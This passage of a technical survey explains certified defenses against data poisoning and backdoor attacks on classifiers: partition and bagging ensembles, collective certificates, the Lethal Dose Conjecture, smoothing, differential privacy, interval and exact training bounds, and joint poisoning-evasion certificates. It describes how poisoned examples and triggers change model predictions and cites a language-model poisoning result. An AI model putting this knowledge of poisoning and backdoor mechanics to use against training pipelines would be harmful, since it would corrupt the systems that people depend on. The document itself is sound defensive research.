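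| Finite Aggregation with run-off, d = 32 | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| Boosted partition with run-off, 16 networks per part | 800 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| Boosted partition with run-off, 32 networks per part | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 27 points over Finite Aggregation comes from the last row. Most of that gain is due to the boosted networks, since adding the run-off to a boosted partition gained at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. The jump between the last two rows is also odd, because doubling the number of networks per part changed the result by less than one point in the paper's other experiments. There is therefore little reason to expect a 27-point gain elsewhere.

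The run-off can slightly lower accuracy when there is little or no poison, because classifiers that got the image wrong also influence the result. But it takes little compute. When added to a plain partition of CIFAR-10 into 50 parts, it beat Finite Aggregation at budgets of 15 and above with a thirty-second of the training.

### Limiting how many subsamples an example can enter

Bagging draws its subsamples at random, so some images appear in far more of them than others, which helps an attacker who knows the draws. If 40 random subsamples each hold 5% of 60,000 images, the average image appears in two, but about 40 images appear in eight or more.

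Hash bagging, from *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, spreads the images evenly. In this example, one hash function divides them into 20 parts of about 3,000, and a second divides them into 20 different parts. Each image is then in exactly two of the 40 subsamples, so inserting or deleting an image changes at most two votes.

Hash bagging certifies far more predictions than random draws do. With 50 classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the certificates for random draws covered none of the 10,000 test predictions at a budget of five insertions or deletions, while those for hash bagging covered 9,307. However, each subsample in that experiment held one-fiftieth of the data, so a single hash function was enough and the method was the same as a plain partition. Certified robustness was highest at this setting, where the subsamples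 cover the data exactly once. Adding classifiers adds votes, but each poisoned image also reaches more of them. Hash bagging lets a defender choose larger or more numerous subsamples than one partition allows, but this does not by itself give a larger certificate.

### One attack on many predictions

Separate certificates each assume an attack aimed at their own input, although a poisoning attacker has only one attack for the whole test set. Suppose five classifiers, trained on disjoint parts, vote on three images:

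| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 | Classifier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | A | A | A | B | B |
| Image 2 | B | B | A | A | A |
| Image 3 | A | A | B | A | B |

Each image gets the label A by three votes to two, so one poisoned example can change any one of the three predictions, and none has a certificate. But no classifier voted for A on all three images. An attacker who controls classifier 3 can change the predictions for images 1 and 2, and one who controls classifier 4 can change those for images 2 and 3. A single poisoned example therefore leaves at least one of the three predictions unchanged.

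A collective certificate does this calculation for a whole test set. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* writes it as an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For hash bagging it has these components:

- **Variables:** one for each classifier, equal to 1 if the attacker controls that classifier and 0 otherwise.
- **Constraint:** among the classifiers that share a hash function, the attacker controls at most as many as there are insertions and deletions, with an alteration counting as two.
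- **Worst case:** a controlled classifier votes however the attacker likes on every test input.
- **Goal:** maximize the number of predictions that change.

Subtracting this maximum from the size of the test set gives the minimum number of predictions that an attack leaves unchanged. Counting only the predictions that were correct before the attack gives a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

The problem is NP-hard, so the solver may run out of time. One remedy is to divide the test set into small groups, solve for the maximum damage to each group separately, and add up the results. The sum never understates the total damage, because it lets the attacker use a different attack on each group. With groups of one, this is the same as counting separate certificates.

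For 50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and five insertions or deletions, separate certificates guaranteed 5,864 correct answers out of 10,000. The full program, stopped at a time limit, guaranteed 5,985, and the grouped version guaranteed 6,147. Grouping gives a looser bound in theory, but it gave a better one here because the solver made more progress on the small problems. On a smaller task, predicting changes in electricity prices with 20 classifiers, separate certificates showed that one insertion or deletion could change at most 142 of 10,000 predictions. The exact collective certificate lowered that limit to 85.

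The collective certificate applies only to the test set it was computed for. It doesn't identify which predictions survive, so a defender worried about one input needs a separate certificate for it.

### Better base classifiers allow more parts

Wang and Feizi propose the data-to-complexity ratio as a rule of thumb for choosing the number of parts. It is the size of the training set divided by the number of examples a single classifier needs to reach the desired accuracy. If a network needs 100,000 photographs, the 1.28 million in ImageNet support about 12 parts, which limits the certificate to at most six insertions or deletions.

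Their backdoor experiments also suggest why ensembles often resist more poison than their certificates guarantee. When 32 training photographs carried the 16-pixel-wide black mark, the attack succeeded on 70.3% of marked test images against a single network and 22.5% against an ensemble of 16. The share of poisoned data was the same for both, but each member of the ensemble had seen only about two marked photographs, which is often too few to learn the association. With 384 marked photographs, or about 24 per member, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time against both. As in the language-model experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage.

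Using more parts without losing accuracy therefore requires a base classifier that learns from less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, achieved this with data augmentation, which trains on automatically modified copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, a classifier reached the same accuracy with half the data, so they could double the number of parts. This roughly doubled the attack size tolerated at a given certified accuracy. On a collection of German traffic signs, that size more than tripled.

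A pretrained encoder, a network that has already learned to turn images into useful features, helps much more. In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. They kept CLIP fixed and trained one simple layer on top of it for each of 1,000 subsamples. The certificates in the table use the bagging measure and are averaged over correctly classified images.

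| Training set | Images | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy with CLIP | Average certificate from scratch | Average certificate with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 5,000 | 55.9% | 97.9% | 5.0 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 56.6% | 90.7% | 20.7 | 359.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 7.2% | 62.9% | 0.06 | 19.5 |

On STL10, a single classifier built on CLIP in the same way reached 98.5% accuracy, less than one point above the ensemble. Training all 1,000 layers took 141 seconds. Retraining the encoder for every subsample took about 13 times as long and used 338 gigabytes of storage instead of 22 megabytes, with almost no gain.

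The certificate covers only the labeled training images. Liu and colleagues assume that nobody has poisoned the 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP, and a defender has to justify that assumption separately.

### Half the members, and enough data for each

Finite Aggregation and the run-off have the same upper limit as a plain partition, m/2, because even a unanimous vote can change once the attacker controls more than half of the classifiers. They therefore help only when the vote is divided. Exceeding this limit requires white-box certificates, which show, from knowledge of how the base classifiers learn, that one poisoned example is not always enough to flip a classifier's vote.

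If a classifier needs s examples to be reasonably accurate, a training set of n examples can be split into about n/s parts, and the certificate is at most about n/(2s). On MNIST, with 60,000 digits and 50 per classifier, that limit is about 600.

Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, no other defense can do much better. Wang and colleagues state it for one input x at a time, since some inputs are harder to learn than others. Let s be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gives x its most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that for every learner and every training set size n, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make the learner no more likely to be right about x than a random guess, using on average at most a constant times n/s insertions and deletions. It excludes learners that ignore their training data, such as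 one that always answers "cat".

If it is true, a partition ensemble is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided that its base classifier learns from as little data as any learner can. Wang and colleagues support it with results for three artificial families of tasks:

- The inputs already fall into one cluster per label, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which cluster. With c labels, it needs on the order of c examples, and poisoning on the order of 1/c of the data defeats it.
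- Every input has an unrelated label that the learner can only memorize. The same relation holds, with the number of possible inputs in place of c.
- Each label has a round Gaussian cloud of inputs. If Δ measures how clearly x belongs to its own cloud, the learner needs at least on the order of c/Δ examples, and poisoning on the order of Δ/c of the data defeats it.

They also give a general argument. Take two possible worlds in which x has different most likely labels, and let δ be the most that any event's probability differs between them. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing about δn examples. When s is close to 1/δ, this is the attack that the conjecture predicts.

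But s can be much larger than 1/δ when labels are noisy. Suppose x has the label A in 51% of examples and B in 49%. A learner needs about 10,000 examples to tell which is more common with 98% confidence, so n/s is 100 for a training set of one million. Yet A leads by about 20,000 examples in that set, so a learner that picks the more common label withstands nearly 20,000 insertions or deletions. This discrepancy grows as the labels approach an even split, so no single constant works for every task. The conjecture needs to exclude very noisy labels or use a different formula for them. The Gaussian result gives only a minimum for s, so it does not settle the matter.

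The conjecture remains unproved for photographs and neural networks, where nobody knows how little data the best possible learner would need. The conjecture also concerns attacks on a single input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that adding up such attacks can overstate the damage to a whole test set, since different inputs may require different poison.

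Learning theorists have proved related limits on average error. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who sees the training set and the test example, including its true label, then changes a fraction η of the training examples. The learner chooses among rules with VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Earlier work showed that if some rule is perfect, the best achievable error is on the order of vη. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that if no rule is perfect, the best achievable error exceeds that of the best rule by about √(vη), apart from logarithmic factors. In both cases, the guarantee becomes empty when η reaches about 1/v. This resembles the conjecture because such a learner needs on the order of v examples.

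To achieve the second rate, the learner must make random choices, although the attacker may see those choices. An attacker can drive a deterministic learner's error close to 1 with a small amount of poison. For example, the numbers of heads and tails in n tosses of a fair coin typically differ by about √n. An attacker who knows the next toss can change that many results and make the learner predict the opposite. A partition ensemble's certificate would be small for such an input, because its classifiers would disagree.

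### A limit from high-dimensional geometry

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, derive limits on robustness to both evasion and poisoning from one fact about high-dimensional spaces, known as concentration of measure. Even a set with a small share of the total probability can lie close to almost every point. For points with n independent coordinates and a set S with probability P(S), they use this bound:

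**probability of being more than b changes away from S ≤ e^(−b²/n) / P(S)**

For evasion, S is the set of inputs that the model misclassifies. Suppose images had 784 independent pixels and a model misclassified 1% of images. Setting b = 85 makes the right side just under 1%, so an attacker could make the model misclassify 99% of images by changing at most 85 pixels in each.

For poisoning, a whole training set is one point, and each example is a coordinate. S is the set of training sets from which a deterministic learner would misclassify x. With 60,000 examples and a 1% chance of this mistake without an attack, an attacker can cause it for 99% of training sets by replacing at most 744 examples with correctly labeled ones. This number grows in proportion to √n, so with 6 million examples it would be about 7,400, a tenth as large a share of the training set.

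The evasion result requires inputs from a concentrated distribution, such as one with independent coordinates, but neighboring pixels in photographs are far from independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated. The poisoning result requires independently drawn training examples, which is a more common assumption. It also requires an attacker who sees the full training set before choosing replacements. The original proofs show only that the attacks exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows how to find them in polynomial time.

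The bound also requires the model to have some chance of error without an attack, so large certificates are still possible when that chance is small enough. A bagging certificate for 1,183 alterations on MNIST is therefore compatible with the bound, even though it exceeds the 744 replacements in the example. If at least half of all clean training sets of 60,000 digits produced models that classified x correctly with that certificate, the bound implies that a model trained on a fresh set would misclassify x with a probability below one in 6 billion.

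## Certifying other learners against poisoned data

Bagging and partitioning work with any learner, but the defender has to train many models, each on a small share of the data. A defender who knows more about how the learner turns data into predictions can use that knowledge instead, and can sometimes certify a single model trained on all the data. These methods differ mainly in what they require of the learner.

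| What the learner must provide | Method | Attack covered | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction that is a weighted sum of the training labels | Smoothing over labels, or an exact count of flips | Label flips | The features are trustworthy but the labels are not |
| Training cheap enough to repeat thousands of times | Smoothing over features | Very small changes to features | Larger changes would be noticed |
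| Randomized training with a known privacy level | Differential privacy | Any change to a few examples | The team already trains privately |
| Gradient descent with a fixed seed | Interval bounds on training | Flips, small changes, replaced examples | An ensemble costs too much and batches are large |
| A linear model and at most a few hundred examples | Exact optimization | Flips, small changes, replaced examples | The dataset is tiny and the worst attack matters |
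| A trusted measure of distance | Nearest neighbors | Any change to a number of examples | A trusted encoder already separates the classes |
| A shallow decision tree | Interval bounds on the choice of splits | Examples the attacker may have added | The data is a table with few columns |

### Random flips in the training labels

Randomized smoothing can vote over noisy copies of the training set just as it votes over noisy copies of an input. Each vote then costs a training run, unless the learner is simple enough for the defender to calculate the vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose such a learner in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They fit a linear classifier to fixed features by least squares, which makes the score for x a weighted sum of the training labels:

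**score(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ**

Each label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of the score is the prediction. The weights depend on x and on the training features, but not on the labels.

The smoothed classifier flips every training label independently with probability q and returns the most likely prediction. Because the flips are independent, a standard inequality (the Chernoff bound) gives an upper limit p on the probability that they change the answer. The defender needs no sampling, so there is no chance of a false certificate. In the form that Mohgaonkar and colleagues give, the prediction is safe against r flips by an attacker if:

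**r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q)))**

If p is one in a million, this certifies 3 flips for q = 10% and 76 flips for q = 40%. Heavier noise hides the attacker's flips better but also raises p, so the defender has to find a noise level at which the classifier still predicts reliably.

The method doesn't cover an attacker who alters features, since that would change the weights. It also doesn't extend to ordinary neural networks, whose predictions are not weighted sums of the labels.

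### Noise in the training images

When the attacker can alter features slightly but not labels, the noise has to go into the features. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) add Gaussian noise to every training image, remove it with a diffusion model, and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this with fresh noise and take a majority vote of the classifiers. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), as when noise is added to test inputs, but here it limits the total change to the training set.

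Training 10,000 CIFAR-10 models took 15 seconds each, or 1.7 days in total on one graphics processor. The models' ordinary accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with the most.

A radius for a whole dataset allows only a small change to each image if the attacker alters many of them. Even if all 10,000 models agreed, σ = 0.5 would give a radius of at most 1.60. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale gives an L2 norm of 1.74, so the certificate would not cover even one image altered that way. If an attacker altered 500 images equally, the certificate would cover an L2 change of at most 0.07 to each, or about a third of a step per value.

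The defense does much better against known attacks than its certificate guarantees. In one test, an attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time against an undefended model. After denoising with σ = 0.1, it succeeded 4% of the time, and accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Hong and colleagues found that even a single training run can give this kind of protection, though without a certificate. The defense requires a diffusion model trained on clean data. RAB and BagFlip, which the next section covers, also randomize the training data, but their certificates cover triggers in the test input as well.

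### Differential privacy as a certificate

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person in the data. It does so by limiting the influence of each example, which also limits a poisoner. *Abstract Gradient Training* gives the standard definition. A randomized training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of models:

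**P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ**

A common way to do this is to clip each example's gradient to a maximum size and add random noise to the sum. The noise then hides what any one example contributed.

To turn this into a poisoning guarantee, let S be the set of models that give x some answer other than A, and set δ to zero for simplicity. Replacing one training example can multiply the probability of S by at most e^ε, and replacing k examples by at most e^(kε). In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this argument to prove that an attacker must alter at least ln(τ)/ε examples to cut the expected value of a positive objective function by a factor of τ.

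Suppose private training produces a model that answers A with probability 95%. With ε = 0.1, an attacker who replaces 23 examples can raise the probability of other answers from 5% to at most 49.9%, so A remains the most likely answer. With ε = 1, the same calculation guarantees this for only 2 replacements, and with ε = 3, for none. A δ of 10⁻⁵ would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the 49.9%.

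This guarantee applies to the probability of an answer over the random noise in training. A team that trains and deploys one private model might get one that disagrees with the majority, and after 23 replacements almost half of the possible models could disagree. To certify a prediction, the team has to train many models with fresh noise, estimate the vote share and deploy the vote. Ma and colleagues also designed attacks on private learners and found that the protection faded as they poisoned more examples, which is consistent with the exponential in the bound.

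The same idea led to an early certificate against evasion. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2019), Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. They added enough noise that a small change to the image could only slightly alter the probability of any answer. Cohen and colleagues later replaced the privacy inequality with the Neyman-Pearson argument, which finds the exact worst case. For the stop sign with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99%, the privacy argument gives a radius of about 0.28 and Cohen's formula gives 1.16.

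### One gradient step with an uncertain parameter

Bound propagation, which follows ranges of values through a trained network, can also follow ranges of parameters through training. After each training step, the certifier stores for every parameter an interval that contains all the values an attacker could have caused. If every model whose parameters lie in the final intervals gives x the same label, the prediction has a certificate.

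Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its gradient on an example with target y is θ − y. Training starts at θ = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.2. Each batch contains four examples with targets 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and the attacker may replace one example in every batch. Training clips each example's gradient to the range from −1 to 1, because otherwise one extreme example could move θ by any amount.

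The clean gradients are −0.3, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.7. Their average is −0.5, so without an attack θ rises to 0.6. An attacker has two extreme options:

- **Push θ up.** Replace the example with gradient −0.3 by one with gradient −1. The average becomes −0.675 and θ rises to 0.635.
- **Hold θ down.** Replace the example with gradient −0.7 by one with gradient +1. The average becomes −0.075 and θ rises only to 0.515.

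After one step, θ therefore lies between 0.515 and 0.635, and both ends are possible.

In the second step, θ is a range, so the gradients are ranges too, and their average lies between −0.664 and 0.026. Interval arithmetic gets the new lower bound on θ, 0.510, by subtracting 0.2 times the highest average from the lowest θ. It gets the upper bound, 0.768, by subtracting 0.2 times the lowest average from the highest θ. But the highest average gradient occurs only when θ is at its highest, so no attack can combine it with the lowest θ. The values that attacks can actually cause run from 0.528 to 0.750.

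| Steps | θ without an attack | Exact range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.515 to 0.635 | 0.515 to 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.680 | 0.528 to 0.750 | 0.510 to 0.768 |
| 5 | 0.836 | 0.556 to 1.001 | 0.374 to 1.183 |
| 7 | 0.895 | 0.568 to 1.111 | 0.176 to 1.504 |

Gradient descent pulls high and low values of θ toward each other. In this example, each step multiplies the width of the exact range by 0.85 and then adds 0.12 for the new poison, so the width can never exceed 0.8. Interval arithmetic misses this effect and multiplies the width by 1.15 instead of 0.85. If the model answers A whenever θ is above 0.5, the interval certificate fails at the third step, although no attack could ever change the answer.

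In real networks, the bounds are loose for other reasons too. The bounds for each parameter assume the worst choice of poisoned examples for that parameter, but a real attacker must choose one set for all parameters. Ranges also lose information inside each forward pass. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) give the example of a small network whose output lies between −4 and 0, for which interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 2. They report that these errors can compound until training with interval bounds diverges, as they had found in their earlier work on FullCert.

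Their remedy is to compute the bounds for each training step exactly and return to intervals only between steps. For the one-parameter model, this would reproduce the exact column of the table. A solver has to find the minimum and maximum of every parameter, so a network with 10,000 parameters requires solving 20,000 optimization problems per step. Bounding the whole of training exactly is harder still, and Lorenz and colleagues call it infeasible in general, even for small networks.

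### What interval bounds can certify

*Abstract Gradient Training*, published in November 2025, gives the fullest account of the interval approach so far. It covers removed examples, replaced examples, and bounded changes to features or labels. For replaced examples, the certificate is valid only if the deployed model was also trained with clipped gradients. Training with the interval version typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

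A small experiment measured how much precision intervals lose in exchange for this speed. A 10-parameter model learned to separate two crescent-shaped clusters from 128 training points, and the attacker could flip one label. The task was small enough to train on all 128 possible poisoned datasets and compare the results with the computed parameter ranges. Intervals took about 2 seconds and gave ranges with a total width of 340. A mixed-integer program that encoded all 14 training steps at once took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15, and each end of each range matched a parameter value produced by an actual label flip.

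Larger batches improve the bounds because a fixed number of poisoned examples has less influence on the average gradient. In the one-parameter example, a single replacement made up a quarter of the batch. On household electricity data, with batches of 10,000, the bounds on prediction error remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter every example. More layers, wider layers and higher learning rates made the bounds worse.

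The method suits fine-tuning because training is short and changes few parameters. In one test, a network first learned to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans, with no examples of drusen (deposits under the retina). Its last layer was then fine-tuned on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen. Certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning only when an attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch. When the attacker could alter pixels instead, changes of slightly more than 0.02 to about 500 scans were enough.

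Many-class problems are harder because intervals handle their usual loss function poorly. For label flips on MNIST, the team first reduced the images to 32 features. The certificate took a few seconds to compute, compared with about 20 hours for a partition ensemble of 3,000 models. It was better than Rosenfeld's smoothing at small budgets, but the partition ensemble was stronger at every budget tested. The ensemble is therefore the better choice on such a task if the defender has enough computing time. Interval bounds are more useful when the deployed system must be a single model, or when the threat is a slight change to many examples, which partitioning handles badly.

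### Exact answers and how far they scale

Interval bounds can fail to certify a model without showing whether an attack exists. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, from February 2026, removes this uncertainty for very small problems. It writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. While it runs, the solver keeps the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the limit, the attack is optimal and the certificate is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

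All the experiments used linear models, with 80, 100 or 320 training examples. With 100 points in two crescents, the solver found an attack and proved it optimal within an hour for up to five label flips, but not for six or more. On 320 diabetes records, it found the most disruptive way to change 50 target values for a regression model, and this attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. Interval methods certified nothing in any of these settings, partly because the datasets were small. The certificate applies to one random seed and one order of the examples.

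These sizes reflect a real difficulty, as Gupta and colleagues proved for linear classifiers. They ask how few training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives x the label the attacker wants. To show that this is NP-complete, they encode a known hard problem, finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link:

1. Each point becomes a training example labeled −1.
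2. Each link becomes an example labeled +1, whose features combine those of its two endpoints with one extra feature.
3. The test input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labeled −1.

A classifier that labels the test input −1 must count the extra feature as negative evidence. To still classify a link as +1, it must then give at least one endpoint a positive weight, which requires flipping that endpoint's label. The minimum number of flips therefore equals the smallest number of points that together touch every link.

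For larger datasets, they compute lower and upper limits on the answer. For the lower limit, they split the data into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. This works because a classifier that fits all the data has to fit every part. For the upper limit, they add many copies of x to the data, labeled as the attacker wants, train a classifier on it and count how many original labels it gets wrong. On 15 datasets with 1,335 to 80,136 examples, the two limits were often far apart. For census records, the largest dataset, the upper limit averaged 2,542 flips and the lower limit averaged 87, and for most test points the lower limit was zero.

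Even a large lower limit is a certificate only for a learner that always fits every training label. A learner that tolerates training errors might give x the attacker's label after fewer flips.

### Nearest neighbors and decision trees

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels x by a vote among the k training examples closest to it. Jia, Liu and colleagues point out in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2022) that this vote is robust without any change to the method. Inserting, deleting or altering one example replaces at most one of the k neighbors. If 900 of 1,000 neighbors vote for A and 100 for B, 400 changes can at most produce a tie.

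The guarantee holds even if all 400 changes are alterations, while a partition ensemble with the same vote covers only 200 alterations. The nearest-neighbor classifier also needs no training. But the distance measure has to come from a source the attacker can't influence, such as an encoder trained on clean data. If the defender learns it from the suspect data, one poisoned example could reorder all the neighbors.

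In *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) assume that an attacker may have contributed up to n of the training examples, so they consider every dataset that remains after removing up to n examples. At each branch of the tree, they calculate a range for how well each possible question separates the classes, keep every question that could be the best, and follow the test input x down all the resulting branches. They certify the prediction if every path ends in the same label. Deep trees have more paths, and each path ends with fewer examples, so the method suits shallow trees.

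### A limit on average loss

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the damage that poisoning can do to a model's average performance. The defender discards outliers and then fits a linear classifier by minimizing its training loss. The attacker may add a given fraction of points, all of which must pass the outlier filter.

Losses are never negative, so the model's total loss on the clean examples is at most its total loss on the clean and poisoned examples together. The learner chooses a linear classifier that minimizes this combined loss, so the loss on the clean examples cannot exceed the largest minimum that any permitted poison could produce. If the training set is representative, the loss on new inputs should be similar.

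The calculation also produces a candidate attack, which shows whether the limit is realistic. Two image datasets were resistant, but on movie reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

Such a limit suits a defender who fears an indiscriminate attack, but it certifies no particular input.

### Counting the flips directly

In April 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues published ScaLabelCert, an exact certificate against label flips that scales to tens of thousands of examples. It builds on LabelCert (Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025), which was exact for very wide neural networks but practical only for a few hundred examples.

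Both methods use the fact that an infinitely wide network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine. This classifier compares x with each training example using a similarity score called a kernel. Here the kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example would change the network's output on another.

A support vector machine gives each training example a weight between zero and a limit C. Normally, flipping one label changes many weights, which makes LabelCert's calculation slow. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that if C is small enough, every example has weight C, whatever the labels are. In a two-class problem, the score is then a sum of labels multiplied by fixed similarities, much like Rosenfeld's, and finding the attack that flips the fewest labels only requires sorting.

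Suppose eight training examples contribute 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −2 and −3 to the score for A, a total of 16. Flipping an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the largest contributions first lowers the total as quickly as possible, to 4 after one flip and −6 after two. The attacker therefore needs at least two flips, so the certificate is 1.

This fast calculation does not contradict the NP-completeness result. Gupta and colleagues ask whether any linear classifier could fit the poisoned labels, whereas ScaLabelCert analyzes one learner whose weights do not depend on the labels.

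An exact count can certify far more flips than smoothing. If 900 of 1,000 equally weighted labels support A, an attacker has to flip at least 400 to produce a tie. With q = 10%, Rosenfeld's formula certifies 103 flips for the smoothed version of this classifier. The formula uses only the probability p, so much of what the defender knows about the votes is lost.

### From flips per member to flips per ensemble

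EnsembleCert, from the same paper, drops the ordinary partition certificate's assumption that one flip is enough to change a vote. For every member of the ensemble and every label, it uses the fewest flips in that member's part of the data that would make the member vote for that label. The certificate follows from the smallest total number of flips that would change the ensemble's answer.

Suppose seven classifiers vote five to two for A over B. An attacker has to turn two votes, so the ordinary certificate is 1. If turning the five A voters would take 25, 35, 40, 50 and 60 flips respectively, the smallest successful attack takes 25 + 35 = 60 flips, and the certificate rises to 59.

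With more than two labels, an attacker can switch a classifier's vote from A to B, which narrows the gap by two votes, or from A to another label that takes fewer changes to the training data, which narrows it by one. Choosing the best mixture is a form of the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve quickly here because the gap is never larger than the number of classifiers. The calculation only requires B to overtake A. If a third label overtakes both, the attack has still changed the answer, and the same calculation for that label finds an attack that needs no more changes.

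On CIFAR-10, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, counting only correctly classified images. With 1,000 parts, each classifier has 50 labels and a single flip often changes its vote, so knowing how many flips it takes to change each vote no longer helps. Certifying with fewer parts is also faster. In tests with the support vector machine, the time per image rose from about 5 seconds with 50 parts to nearly 2 minutes with 500.

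The advantage of few parts depends on strong regularization, a training penalty that limits how much any one label can affect the model. The figures of 219 and 173 were obtained with the penalty's strength, λ, set to 100. At λ = 0.01 the trend reverses, and the median certificate grows almost in proportion to the number of parts. The change happens between λ = 1 and λ = 5. Levine and Feizi's label-flip variant, which uses many ordinary networks, had already exceeded 219 on CIFAR-10, certifying at least half of all test images against more than 300 flips.

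### When one model beats its own ensemble

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified single models trained on all the data, and these withstood more label flips than ensembles of the same learner. On CIFAR-10, a single model still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while an ordinary certificate for an ensemble with 1,000 parts can never exceed 500 flips. On the MNIST digits 1 and 7, the single model's certified accuracy was still close to 80% at the number of flips where the best ensemble, which had 10 parts, reached zero.

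An example with 10,000 equally weighted labels suggests why. Suppose the labels support A over B by 7,000 to 3,000. An attacker needs 2,001 flips to change a single model's prediction to B. Now divide the labels into ten parts, each split 700 to 300. The attacker can turn one part with 201 flips and needs only six parts, which takes 1,206 flips. The other four parts still support A by a wide margin, but the extra votes there don't affect the result.

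This reasoning applies only to learners that already base each prediction on many labels. If flipping one label can change a single model's prediction, dividing the data adds protection that the model lacks. The reasoning is also limited to label flips. An attacker who could insert images might place them very close to x, where the kernel would give them far more influence than any existing label has.

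The main caveat is that networks match kernels exactly only at infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the outputs differ, with high probability, by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w. The factor ln(w)/√w is 0.22 for 1,000 units and still 0.014 for a million. The certificate does not account for this difference, so for a real network it is an approximation rather than a proof.

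A defender can avoid the problem by deploying the kernel classifier itself, for which the count is exact. This would lose little in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where the network had one hidden layer with no nonlinear activation and worked on features from a separately trained encoder. For finite networks, EnsembleCert can instead use interval bounds on training to bound how many training-data changes it takes to alter each member's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this with linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy was well above that of the ordinary partition certificate. The calculation was so slow that they tested only small numbers of parts.

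## Certifying against poisoned data and altered inputs together

A certificate against backdoors has to cover changes to the training data and the input at once. Computing separate poisoning and evasion certificates is not enough in general, because the evasion certificate applies only to the model trained on D, and poisoning changes the model.

### Why two certificates do not add up

An attack that turns D into D′ and x into x′ involves four possible answers:

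| | Original input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on D** | A(D, x) | A(D, x′) |
| **Trained on D′** | A(D′, x) | A(D′, x′) |

An evasion certificate for D and x proves that the two answers in the top row are equal. A poisoning certificate proves that the two answers in the left column are equal. Neither certificate covers the bottom-right answer, which is the one a backdoor attacker cares about.

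Separate certificates against evasion and poisoning can both hold while the joint certificate fails, even for a model with a single weight w. The model gives an input x the score wx − 0.4 and answers A if the score is positive. Training on clean data gives w = 1, and the input is x = 0.5. An evasion attacker can move x by up to 0.05, and a poisoner can move w by up to 0.15.

| Attack | Lowest w | Lowest x | Lowest score |
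|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Evasion only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Poisoning only | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.0175 |

Halving both budgets would make the joint certificate hold in this example, but no such rule works for every model. Suppose poisoning produces a network that gives the same answers as the clean one unless a certain corner pixel is white. The poison doesn't change the answer for an image without that white pixel, so a poisoning certificate for the image can be valid. The clean network may ignore the corner pixel, so its evasion certificate can have a large radius, but turning that pixel white still changes the poisoned network's answer.

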